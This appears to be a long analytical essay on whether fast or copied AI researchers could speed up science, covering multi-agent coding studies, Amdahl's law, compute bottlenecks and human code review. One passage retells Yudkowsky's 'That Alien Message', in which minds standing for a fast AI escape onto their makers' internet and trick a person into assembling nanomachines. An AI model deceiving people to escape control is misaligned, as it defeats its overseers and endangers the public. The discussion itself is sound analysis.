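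Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for similar effects among AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task on their own. They gave eight web-programming tasks to groups of 1 to 32 agents and counted the tokens used. The number of tokens per agent fell until a group had about eight members, then rose, so beyond that size the total grew faster than the group. If the agents had only been dividing a fixed amount of work, tokens per agent would have kept falling. But the token count doesn't measure the quality of the programs, and an agent that uses few tokens may have done little work. When Wu and colleagues organised agents as a surgical team, the results were about as good as those of existing systems and used about as many tokens, but took longer.

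### What copies can skip

Copies avoid some of these difficulties. A new copy of a researcher who has spent five years on a project knows the project as well as the original does, so it can contribute immediately, unlike the newcomers Brooks described. At first, the two also know each other's abilities and intentions as well as their own, and they use words in the same way, so their messages can be very short. These advantages fade as the copies specialise, and after ten subjective years in different fields they may need to explain their terms to each other.

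Making the copy also takes time. Sending an emulation over a 100-gigabit link takes 29 hours, which is 3.3 subjective years for a colleague running at a thousand times human speed. Sending a language model with 400 gigabytes of weights over the same link would take 32 seconds, or about nine subjective hours.

AI agents today mostly lack this advantage, because each starts with the model's general training but no memory of the project. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working on one program. Each new session had no memory of earlier ones and spent significant time orienting itself, so Carlini had the agents keep detailed progress files for later sessions.

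Inheriting all of the original's memory can also hold a copy back. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) examined programs that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours, until it had almost stopped making progress. It compared letting the same session continue with giving the code to sessions that had an empty memory. The fresh sessions were ahead after an hour in all six comparisons, though in five of them the old and fresh sessions ended up close together. In the sixth, the old session spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later its program still passed the same tests as before. A copied researcher would likewise inherit the original's fixations, so a group might benefit from starting some of its copies from an earlier state.

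### What copies still have to do

Combining what separate copies have learned is much harder than copying them. When two emulations spend a year in different fields, their synapses change, and there is no known way to add one emulation's changes to the other's, so they would have to teach each other. If a hundred copies each spent ten subjective years on a different field and could teach its essentials in one year, a copy would need another 99 subjective years of lessons to learn the essentials of every field.

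Language models have the same difficulty, because agents usually communicate in words. A developer could train a new model on everything the copies wrote, but that takes time and leaves out whatever they didn't write down. Kim, Gu and colleagues mention in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) that models might one day share their internal activations directly, which could make communication much more efficient, but they did not test this.

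Copies also gain less from discussion if they all know the same things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves that when every agent has the same evidence, discussion cannot add information about the answer. It may still help them think, but so might thinking longer alone. When the evidence is split among them, they may have to share all of it. For example, suppose three copies each see one fair coin toss and want to know whether the number of heads is odd. Any two of them learn nothing about the answer by combining their results, but all three together can determine it.

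A group can share evidence and still use it poorly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran an experiment in which each agent received a different part of the evidence. After debating, agents built on a freely available model scored below chance on questions with four possible answers.

### One agent against a team

Many reports of successful AI teams compare them with a single agent that did far less thinking. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that sends other agents to search the web. This team beat a single agent by 90.2 percent on an internal test. One task, finding every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, was easy to divide by company. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used four times as many. In a related test, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent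 of the variation in results.

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on the same budget, across 260 combinations of model, team and task. Most teams had at most four members. In the first kind of team, the members did not communicate. In the second they debated, in the third they worked under a leader, and in the fourth they had a leader and also communicated directly with each other.

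| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average. The financial questions suited teams because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A team assigned one member to the recipe, another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and a third to the only necessary work. Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks.

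These results say more about dividing tasks than about running a large research group. The average trial had a budget of only 4,800 tokens, a few thousand words, so messages quickly used up the space for reasoning. It is also not entirely clear that the teams' budgets matched a single agent's, since the paper elsewhere puts the teams' token use at 1.6 to 6.2 times as high. Kim and colleagues estimate from these small teams that the number of turns grows roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, and they expect a team of ten to need 157 turns where one agent needs seven. That figure would depend heavily on how the team is organised, since teams of three took 11 turns when the agents didn't communicate and 26 when they debated.

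On questions that require chaining several facts together, Tran and Kiela found that a single agent did at least as well as every kind of team they tested, within the margin of error, at every token budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which left neither room to reason. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and similarly found that teams were on average about four percentage points less accurate than single models that could think for as long or try several times. In one of those studies, a single attempt was right 67 percent of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5 percent of the time. But a vote on the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7 percent of the time, so the debate reduced accuracy.

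The thought experiment needs a comparison of finishing times as well as one at equal budget, because an owner with hardware to spare may not mind a wasteful team if it finishes sooner. Lyu and colleagues measured cost and time on tasks that take an agent between twenty minutes and an hour, such as writing a whole program from its description. They let a lead agent call on up to 20 helpers, and it typically used seven to ten.

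With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team took 40.2 minutes to rebuild existing programs, compared with 39.3 for a single agent. It passed 77.4 percent of the hidden tests instead of 76.2 percent, at 3.2 times the cost. When writing Python libraries, the team took 19.3 minutes instead of 26.6 and scored about three points higher, at 3.8 times the cost. The library tests checked each part separately, but the rebuilt programs could pass no tests until their parts were connected, and the teams connected them later than single agents did.

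On hard programs, teams scored 8.8 points higher than single agents, mostly because they checked their work more thoroughly. Adding one sentence telling a single agent to test the original program before starting raised its score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%. With two later models, the team's advantage shrank to 6.0 and then 2.8 points as single agents improved. Lyu and colleagues also ran three much longer tasks, telling the lead agent to use its helpers aggressively. On one task, the team beat a single agent at equal cost in less than half the time, but on another the single agent won.

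None of these teams came close to a speedup equal to its number of members. However, the agents chose how to split the work themselves, and they hadn't trained together for years, as human research teams often have. The results are therefore better evidence about present agents than about what ideal copies could achieve.

### Projects with many agents

In a larger project, Carlini's 16 agents spent two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions writing a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The compiler has 100,000 lines and cost just under $20,000 to produce. It can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

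Carlini appointed no leader. Agents claimed a problem by adding a file to a shared folder, and an agent that tried to claim a problem already taken had to pick another. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing. But building Linux was one large task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, which made sixteen agents no better than one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with an existing compiler and only a random selection of files with the new one, so that each agent met different bugs. A human devised this division of labour, and it required a finished compiler to compare against, which a group doing original research would not have.

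New features often broke old ones, and towards the end the agents could make little progress. Their compiler produced slower code than the existing compiler did with all its optimisations off. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* reports that Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, reviewed the work and was generally impressed, but found the agents' compiler closer to a competent textbook implementation than to an experimental research compiler.

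The software company Cursor went further, running hundreds of agents on a single project and producing over a million lines of code, according to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Agent Autonomous Coding Systems* (2026) reports that the agents first coordinated as equals, but they delayed each other with locks and avoided risky work. Cursor then introduced a hierarchy in which planners set tasks for workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether the project was finished (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). One result was a web browser written in about a week. Neither Cursor nor Carlini gave the same job to a single agent, so we cannot tell how much time the extra agents saved. Lines of code are also a poor measure of the work done, since agents often duplicate each other's code.

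Somebody also has to check that the pieces of work fit together. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes two agents working on the same program, where one writes a function that returns a list and the other writes code that expects a dictionary, a different way of storing data. Their changes combine without any warning, and the program fails. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) traces such failures to agents that work from out-of-date information. Fast minds at a distance would have this problem however careful they were, because news of a colleague's change can't reach them faster than light.

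*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes assigning each agent a separate part of the code and setting the order for combining the parts, all before work starts. Tools that warn of conflicts as they arise suit people who work for hours on a change, but agents may finish one in seconds. Planning ahead requires knowing how the parts depend on each other, which is often part of what a research group is trying to find out.

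## Experiments, computers and people that do not speed up

Even perfectly coordinated copies would have to wait for things that do not speed up with them. If a laboratory spends half its time thinking and half waiting for cell cultures to grow, infinitely fast thinking would only halve the total time.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Let *f* be the share of a project's calendar time that goes on thought, and suppose thought speeds up by a factor of *s*. The thinking then takes *f*/*s* of the original time, the rest takes as long as before, and the project runs

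$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

times as fast.

| Share of time that is thought | *s* = 30 | *s* = 1,000 | *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 23 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 29 | 500 | 999 |

A project that is 90 percent thought gains almost nothing when the mind goes from a thousand times human speed to a million. Finishing thirty years of research in three weeks requires the whole project to run about 520 times as fast. At a thousand times human speed, thirty years of thought take 11 days, which leaves ten days for waiting, so the original project can have included at most ten days of it.

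*f* is easy to overestimate because people fill their waiting time with other work. Suppose a biologist starts a month-long culture and spends the month analysing the previous one. A mind at a thousand times human speed would finish the analysis in 44 minutes and wait the rest of the month for the culture, even though the biologist's diary would show a project made up entirely of thought. *f* should include only the time when thought alone is delaying the project, which in this case is close to zero.

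### Cells, stars and slow computers

Drug research involves a lot of waiting. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025; not the Charles Jones whose equation contains *λ*) describes the steps towards a cancer drug. Researchers identify a mutation that drives the cancer, work out the structure and function of the protein involved, and look for a compound that disrupts the process without serious side effects. They then test the compound in cells, in animals and in people. The program AlphaFold made predicting protein structures enormously faster, but Jones thinks this alone did not speed up drug design much.

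Thinking can shorten the search for a compound, but a trial that measures five-year survival still takes at least five years. For a mind running at a thousand times human speed, that wait is at least 5,000 subjective years.

Astronomers also depend on events they can't hurry. A planet with a one-year orbit passes in front of its star once a year, so observing three passes takes at least two years. In particle physics, a detector that records ten rare events a year takes a decade to record a hundred. A larger detector would record them faster, but it would take time to build.

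Fast minds would find ordinary computers slow. A programmer thinking a million times faster than a human would wait a subjective year for a program that takes half a minute to compile or run. A processor running at two billion cycles a second would complete only 2,000 cycles per subjective second. A screen that refreshes 60 times a second would show a new picture every four and a half subjective hours, and a ten-gigabit internet connection would seem about as slow as a modem from the early 1990s.

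The programmer would still need the computer. If a person takes ten seconds to add two long numbers, a mind running at a million times human speed can add 100,000 pairs a second. A processor that adds two billion pairs a second is 20,000 times faster than that.

Running many jobs at once would reduce the waiting. If a human programmer spends a tenth of the time waiting for the machine, faster thought alone can speed up the work by a factor of ten at most. If the programmer can divide the project into a hundred independent pieces, write them all, and test them at once on a hundred machines, waiting falls to a thousandth of the original project time and the limit rises to 1,000. But by the time test results arrive, the programmer may have spent a subjective year on other pieces and forgotten how the tested one works. Careful notes would help with that, and so would a faster compiler, since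 a programmer running at a million times human speed could do 100,000 subjective years of work on one in about five weeks.

At a thousand times human speed, the same half-minute wait lasts about eight subjective hours, which is inconvenient but manageable. A week-long simulation takes 19 subjective years. Fast minds would therefore do best at work that needs little computing, such as writing or pure mathematics.

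### Bottlenecks in a research budget

Amdahl's law divides a project into time that shrinks and time that doesn't. Jones instead starts with a research budget and a large number of tasks. Machines do some of the tasks and people do the rest. "Machines" here means all research equipment, from AI to microscopes. The laboratory divides its budget among the tasks so as to make the fastest progress it can, and its progress depends on an average of its output on all of them. In symbols,

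$$\dot{Z} = \zeta Z^{\varphi}\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta}.$$

*Z* is whatever the research aims to improve, such as the efficiency of solar cells, and $\dot{Z}$ is how fast it improves. The output on task *j* is *r*(*j*), *ζ* is a constant, and *φ* determines whether progress gets easier or harder as *Z* rises. The strength of the bottlenecks depends on *θ*, which sets how the outputs are averaged. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, and output on one rises from 1 to 1,000 while output on the other stays at 1.

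| *θ* | Kind of average | Overall output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary | 500 |
| 0 | geometric | 32 |
| −1 | harmonic | 2.0 |
| −∞ | the lowest value | 1 |

The lower *θ* is, the more the worst task holds back the rest. Amdahl's law corresponds to *θ* = −1, so the table gives a twofold gain for that value, the same as for a project that is half thinking.

Jones asks what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at certain tasks. Let *q* be the share of today's budget that goes on the tasks that don't improve. For any *θ* below 0, his results reduce to a maximum gain of

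$$q^{(1-\theta)/\theta},$$

which is 1/*q*² when *θ* is −1. He takes a third of research spending to go on machine tasks and two thirds on human ones, in line with official figures on the share that pays for labour. The last two rows of the next table are not among his examples but follow from the same formula.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | *q* | Largest gain in progress |
|---|---|---|
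| Half of machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |
| Half of machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 18 times |
| All human tasks and no machine tasks | 1/3 | 9 times |

The gain of 225 times requires infinitely productive telescopes, accelerators and centrifuges as well as brilliant AI. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks and the other instruments stay as they are, automating 90 percent of human tasks raises progress by a factor of at most 18. The last row, with infinitely fast minds in an otherwise unchanged laboratory, comes closest to the thought experiment. It still overstates the gain, because it counts all human work as thought, including handling samples and caring for patients.

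These gains are in progress per dollar, and they may not all show up as earlier results. The 2.25 is the product of two gains of 1.5. The first follows from Amdahl's law when the machine tasks become free, and the second comes from spending the saved third of the laboratory's budget on the remaining tasks. Extra money might pay for more patients in a clinical trial, but it can't shorten a five-year wait for results. Where money doesn't speed up the remaining tasks, only the first gain counts, so 2.25 falls to 1.5 and the gain in the last row falls from nine to three.

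Jones applies his model to a scenario very close to the thought experiment. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined millions of AI "geniuses in a datacenter", each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. At *θ* = −1, Jones finds that these AIs could speed up progress tenfold only if they could do about half of the research tasks that people do now.

All of this depends on *θ*, and there is little evidence for its value. In earlier work, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for each of hundreds of fields and found it to be below 0 in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But they compared projects with different people, not different machines, and their data can't have included anyone a thousand times as productive as a normal researcher.

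Jones also points out that a computer can now run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up by anything like as much. That suggests a low *θ*, but regressions may also never have been a large part of economics. If they were one percent of the work, making them a billion times faster would raise progress by only 23 percent, even at *θ* = 0, where there is no ceiling.

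*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses nearly the same spending figures with *θ* = 0. It puts labour at about 70 percent of research spending and therefore assumes that research input grows as the 0.7th power of thought. A thousand times as much thought would count as 126 times as much research, before allowing for duplicated work. In Jones's model with *θ* = −1, making all human tasks a thousand times as productive raises progress about eight times. The sixteenfold difference comes almost entirely from the choice of *θ*. The more optimistic model also allows that there may be fixed delays of a few years before extra research produces new technology, which would rule out results in weeks.

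### Ways round a bottleneck

A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience about 83 years during a month-long experiment. It could use that time to plan, working out in advance what every possible result would mean.

Suppose the mind wants to find which of 1,024 doses of a drug is the lowest that affects cells, and each culture takes a month to show whether one dose works. Trying the doses in order, one at a time, could take 85 years. If the mind always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs ten cultures and ten months. No plan can guarantee an answer with fewer cultures, because each one gives only a yes-or-no result.

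It could also run many cultures at once. With 31 cultures a month, it can split the range into 32 parts and then split the part containing the answer the same way, so it finishes in two months after 62 cultures. With 1,023 cultures, it finishes in one month. Finishing sooner requires more materials and laboratory space, and the search takes at least a month however many cultures it runs.

Smaller or simpler experiments can be much quicker. Some bacteria divide every twenty minutes, while human cells typically take about a day. But the less an experiment resembles what researchers care about, the less they can learn from it, which is why drug developers still test on people. Researchers can also save time by stopping an experiment as soon as the result is clear, but this doesn't help when an effect takes years to appear, as some side effects do.

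Researchers who simulate an experiment wait for a computer instead of for nature. Simulation works best where they know the underlying rules and the calculation takes little computing, as with many engineering designs. But it can be slower than the real process: the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku ran about 32 times slower than real time. Researchers also can't discover from a simulation alone that its rules are wrong.

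Faster equipment, like that in Yudkowsky's scenario, can remove delays in handling and measurement, but existing laboratories and factories have to build the first of it. Some delays also come from the process being studied. For example, a robot that can feed ten thousand cultures an hour doesn't make the cells divide any faster.

Fast minds might skip some experiments by getting more out of existing data. When they need new data, they could choose experiments better and run several at once. If a project now consists of sixty one-month experiments in a row, better choices might cut that to twenty, and running five at a time might fit those into four rounds. The project would finish fifteen times as fast, but it would still take four months.

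### Can thought replace computing power?

Many of these methods are easiest to use in AI research, where experiments run on computers. Researchers often test an idea by training a model, and they can train a small one, stop early, or run several versions at once. Yet AI researchers in interviews often name computing power as the main limit on their work. In a "software intelligence explosion", AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without new hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes two obstacles to such fast progress. A fixed stock of computers can run only so many experiments at once, and training a new generation of models may take months.

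Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If wages rise by one percent relative to the price of computing power, AI companies respond by using *σ* percent more computing power per employee. When *σ* is above 1, labor and computing power are substitutes, and enough thought can make up for a lack of computers. When it is below 1, they are complements, and progress can rise only so far if only one of them grows. Jones's *θ* equals (*σ* − 1)/*σ*, so either can be calculated from the other.

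With computing power fixed and thought multiplied by *s*, research runs

$$\left[\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}s^{\theta}\right]^{1/\theta}$$

times as fast, if the two inputs start with equal weight. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this formula to compare the ceilings that different values of *θ* imply.

| *θ* | Ceiling with unlimited thought | 1,000 times as much thought | 1,000,000 times as much |
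|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 | 24 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 18 | 109 |
| 0 | none | 32 | 1,000 |

The research institute Epoch AI had argued for a low ceiling, citing an estimate that *σ* is 0.7 for labour and equipment in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a *θ* of about −0.4. Forethought replies that estimates from other industries, which range from about −1.2 to −0.15, are a poor guide to AI research because they usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by about a factor of two. A software intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many powers of ten.

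Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a higher *θ*, perhaps because firms need time to find methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Humans might take years to find them, but fast minds could do it in days or weeks. Most estimates describe the effect of adding workers, not of making existing ones think faster.

Forethought's most specific argument is that experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve. If a better algorithm trains the same model with half the computing power, a company can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models. But over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer experiments close to that size. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress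 in algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought says it hasn't. This is a good argument against a strict limit, although progress in algorithms is hard to measure.

Forethought also thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible, given how much researchers could gain from better ideas, smaller experiments and more efficient code. It concludes that *θ* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, an estimate that rests on judgement and conversations with AI researchers. Even if the estimate is right, the formula gives a gain of only 10 to 32 times for a thousand times as much thought, far short of the 520 times needed to do thirty years of research in three weeks.

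Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from figures on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies' use of it per employee grew even faster than its relative price fell. The resulting estimate of *σ* was 2.58, which makes thought and computing power good substitutes.

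They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments near the size of a company's largest models, and estimated *σ* at −0.10. A negative *σ* is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value of 0 would mean that extra thought achieves nothing without more large experiments. With equal weights, a thousand times as much thought would make research about 330 times as fast in the first case and no faster in the second.

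The data don't show which of these is right, because there are only 27 observations and some are partly guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research computing to training computing at only one company in one year, and they assumed it held for every company in every year. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because that estimate treats the number of large experiments as having barely changed.

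More recent work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements but leaves the computing power for experiments to later research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies three quantities that determine how quickly AI might improve itself, and describes the effect of more capable AI on research effort as the hardest to measure.

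A fixed stock of computers can also do more as research progresses. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of training language models has recently doubled about every six months. If fast minds made training ten times as efficient, a model that would have taken three months to train could be matched in quality by one trained in nine days. But so far AI companies have often used such savings to train better models instead of finishing sooner. The minds would also have to find the improvements first, and a mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience the original three-month run as 250 years.

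### When people are the slow part

Some of the best measurements of a bottleneck come from software development, because AI has made writing code much faster while people still do many of the other steps. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, to agents that carry out whole tasks on their own. The next table shows the combined effect of all the tools after about half a year.

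| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work of reviewing code, combining it and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and that work, which corresponds to a *θ* of −3, an even tighter bottleneck than Jones assumes.

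The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The 180 percent rise in commits includes those made by autonomous agents, but the 30 percent rise in releases excludes any effect of those agents, because the data did not allow a separate estimate. Without the agents, commits rose by about 145 percent. Releases may also lag behind coding, and a developer who writes twice as much may put more into each release instead of releasing twice as often. Lines of code are an even worse measure, since AI tools often use more lines than a person would for the same job. Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

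Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Developers have published more new apps since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased on any of the four. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. If the limit is how many apps people have time to try, faster programmers can do little to increase total use.

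*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code reviewers at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. In their main estimate, He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI and the rest to changes across the company.

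The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. By these figures, the number of pull requests with no human review grew roughly ninefold.

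The company doubled its output per developer partly by taking people out of a slow step. Quality did not obviously suffer, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, but that measure misses unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain. Pull requests are also only a proxy for productivity. The company had unusually good conditions, with no spending limit on AI tools and many new programs to work on, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

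Human reviewers show signs of checking code less thoroughly elsewhere, too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not AI had visibly helped write it. The share of pull requests that people reviewed was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones, but this gap disappeared when each contributor was given equal weight.

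Neither software study tested minds that could do the whole job, since the tools wrote code for people who still chose the projects and decided what to release. Copies of a human researcher could do those things too, and they could review one another's work at their own speed. Human review would then slow the work only where people insisted on it, and the company's experience suggests they may give up some of it under pressure. But copies that share a mistaken belief may all approve the same mistake. Outsiders also control some decisions in drug research. If a regulator takes a month to approve a trial, a mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience the wait as 83 years.

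## How much can be found by thinking alone

A mind waiting 83 subjective years for a regulator can spend them thinking about the data it already has. Two essays from 2008 take opposite views of how much it would find.

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second. Read as binary digits, the changes form a grid of about 4.2 million bits, which takes a month and a half to arrive. Scientists study the grid for ten years before any more data comes, and one of their theories is that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. Later grids confirm this and let them work out much of that world's physics. Earth turns out to be a simulation, and its makers, who are not very intelligent, are trying to teach it the word "rock". The humans talk their way onto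 the makers' internet, read a few physics papers, and trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. All of this takes three days for the makers and half a billion years for the humans.

The humans in the story stand for a fast AI, and the makers for us. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using all the information in what he saw. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple on a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame.

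Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, argued against the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he called "thinkism", in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. He agreed that machines might become smarter than people before 2045 and that they would speed up science. But he held that nobody could work out how cells age by thought alone, because nobody has the data to pick out the right hypothesis. Collecting the data would take months or years of experiments on living things. He added that without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new".

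Both writers accept that a mind needs some evidence. Yudkowsky says that a reasoner can't expect one more bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. He objects only to the assumption that people are anywhere near this limit. The two therefore disagree about whether existing data would be enough to answer the questions people care about, given sufficient thought. Neither essay settles this. Yudkowsky shows that people could be far from the limit in general, but not that they are far from it on ageing or fusion. Kelly lists problems that people haven't solved with the data they have, but we should expect such problems whichever writer is right.

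The story also supports Kelly more than its moral suggests. During the ten-year silence, the best minds on Earth can't decide between the two surviving theories of the grid. The first 128 bits of the second grid, about two minutes of data, are enough to decide between them. The third grid then forces a major revision of the winning theory. The humans also rely on the makers' own experiments and laboratories to act on the makers' world.

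The speed in the story is extreme, too. Half a billion years in three days is a speed-up of about 60 billion times. A mind running at a million times human speed would have about 8,200 years in the same three days. It would have nine hours between two frames of an ordinary video, whereas Yudkowsky gives his civilisation ten years for each frame.

### Choosing between theories

Bayes' rule shows what thought can and can't do with a fixed body of evidence. For two theories *A* and *B* and evidence *E*,

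$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}.$$

If both theories make the evidence equally probable, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, even after a thousand years of study. But the study might produce a third theory that nobody had considered, or show that *A* and *B* assign different probabilities to some observation already on record.

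Thinking alone might also show that one theory is simpler than the other. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses a method named after Solomonoff, whose model of artificial researchers came first in this history. Each extra bit in the shortest program that expresses a theory halves the theory's starting probability, so a theory whose program is ten bits shorter than its rival's starts out 1,024 times as probable. Nobody can carry out the full calculation, because it covers every possible program, and the simpler theory is sometimes wrong.

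General relativity is the best historical example of a discovery made mainly by thinking. In 1907, Einstein realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, so gravity and acceleration must be closely related. By 1912, he had concluded that he needed a theory of curved space and time, and his friend Marcel Grossmann introduced him to the geometry that Riemann had invented decades earlier. They published a first version of the theory in 1913, but its equations were wrong. Einstein found the right ones in November 1915. He had almost no new data in those eight years, and each step depended on the one before.

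Einstein did have old data. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by 43 arcseconds a century according to later measurements. Einstein's 1913 theory accounted for only 18 of these arcseconds, while his 1915 theory, general relativity, accounted for all 43. His thinking had turned a puzzle more than fifty years old into strong evidence. A webcam video of a falling apple could not have provided this evidence, because relativity changes the apple's fall by only about one part in a billion. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, but only because he says that the reasoner would consider general relativity, not that it would know the theory to be true.

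A mind running at a thousand times human speed could have done Einstein's eight years of work on general relativity in under three days, or less if it skipped the years around 1910 that he spent mostly on quantum theory. But the best-known test of the theory, measuring how the Sun bends starlight, required a total eclipse. These happen about every 18 months, so the mind might have had to wait more than a thousand subjective years for one.

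Einstein also provides evidence against relying on thought alone. He spent about thirty years, until his death in 1955, looking for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism, and he failed. Physicists still knew little about the nuclear forces, which any such theory would have to cover. At a thousand times human speed, he could have done the same thinking in 11 days and still failed without that knowledge.

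Many open questions look more like this second case. Astronomers have strong evidence that most of the matter in the universe is invisible, but the masses of the particles that could explain it span dozens of powers of ten. Theorists can rule out some of these particles by studying existing observations more closely, but they can't choose between two that would have left the same traces in every observation so far.

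Kelly still goes too far when he says that physicists would learn nothing new without a collider. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, though experimenters needed a collider to confirm it in 2012. In medicine, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed in 1986 that one set of papers described the blood changes in Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and another set showed that fish oil had the opposite effects. Neither set mentioned the other. From this reading, he proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial three years later found that it helped some patients.

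Protein folding, which the believers in Kelly's essay expected an AI to solve in hours, partly supports both sides. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from existing data, without running any experiments of its own. But that data consisted of more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about fifty years.

### Prediction and practice

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, treats intelligence as the ability to learn from little data which actions will work. He accepts that prediction has hard limits. Weather forecasters, for example, have few measurements compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and small errors in them grow. If errors double every *τ* days, a forecast that starts with an error of *ε* stays within a tolerable error of *Δ* for

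$$T = \tau \log_2\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

days. With errors that double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only twenty days. A faster thinker could improve the model but not the measurements. Like Yudkowsky, however, Sotala points out that people needn't be close to such limits, and he thinks AI could still predict substantially better than they do.

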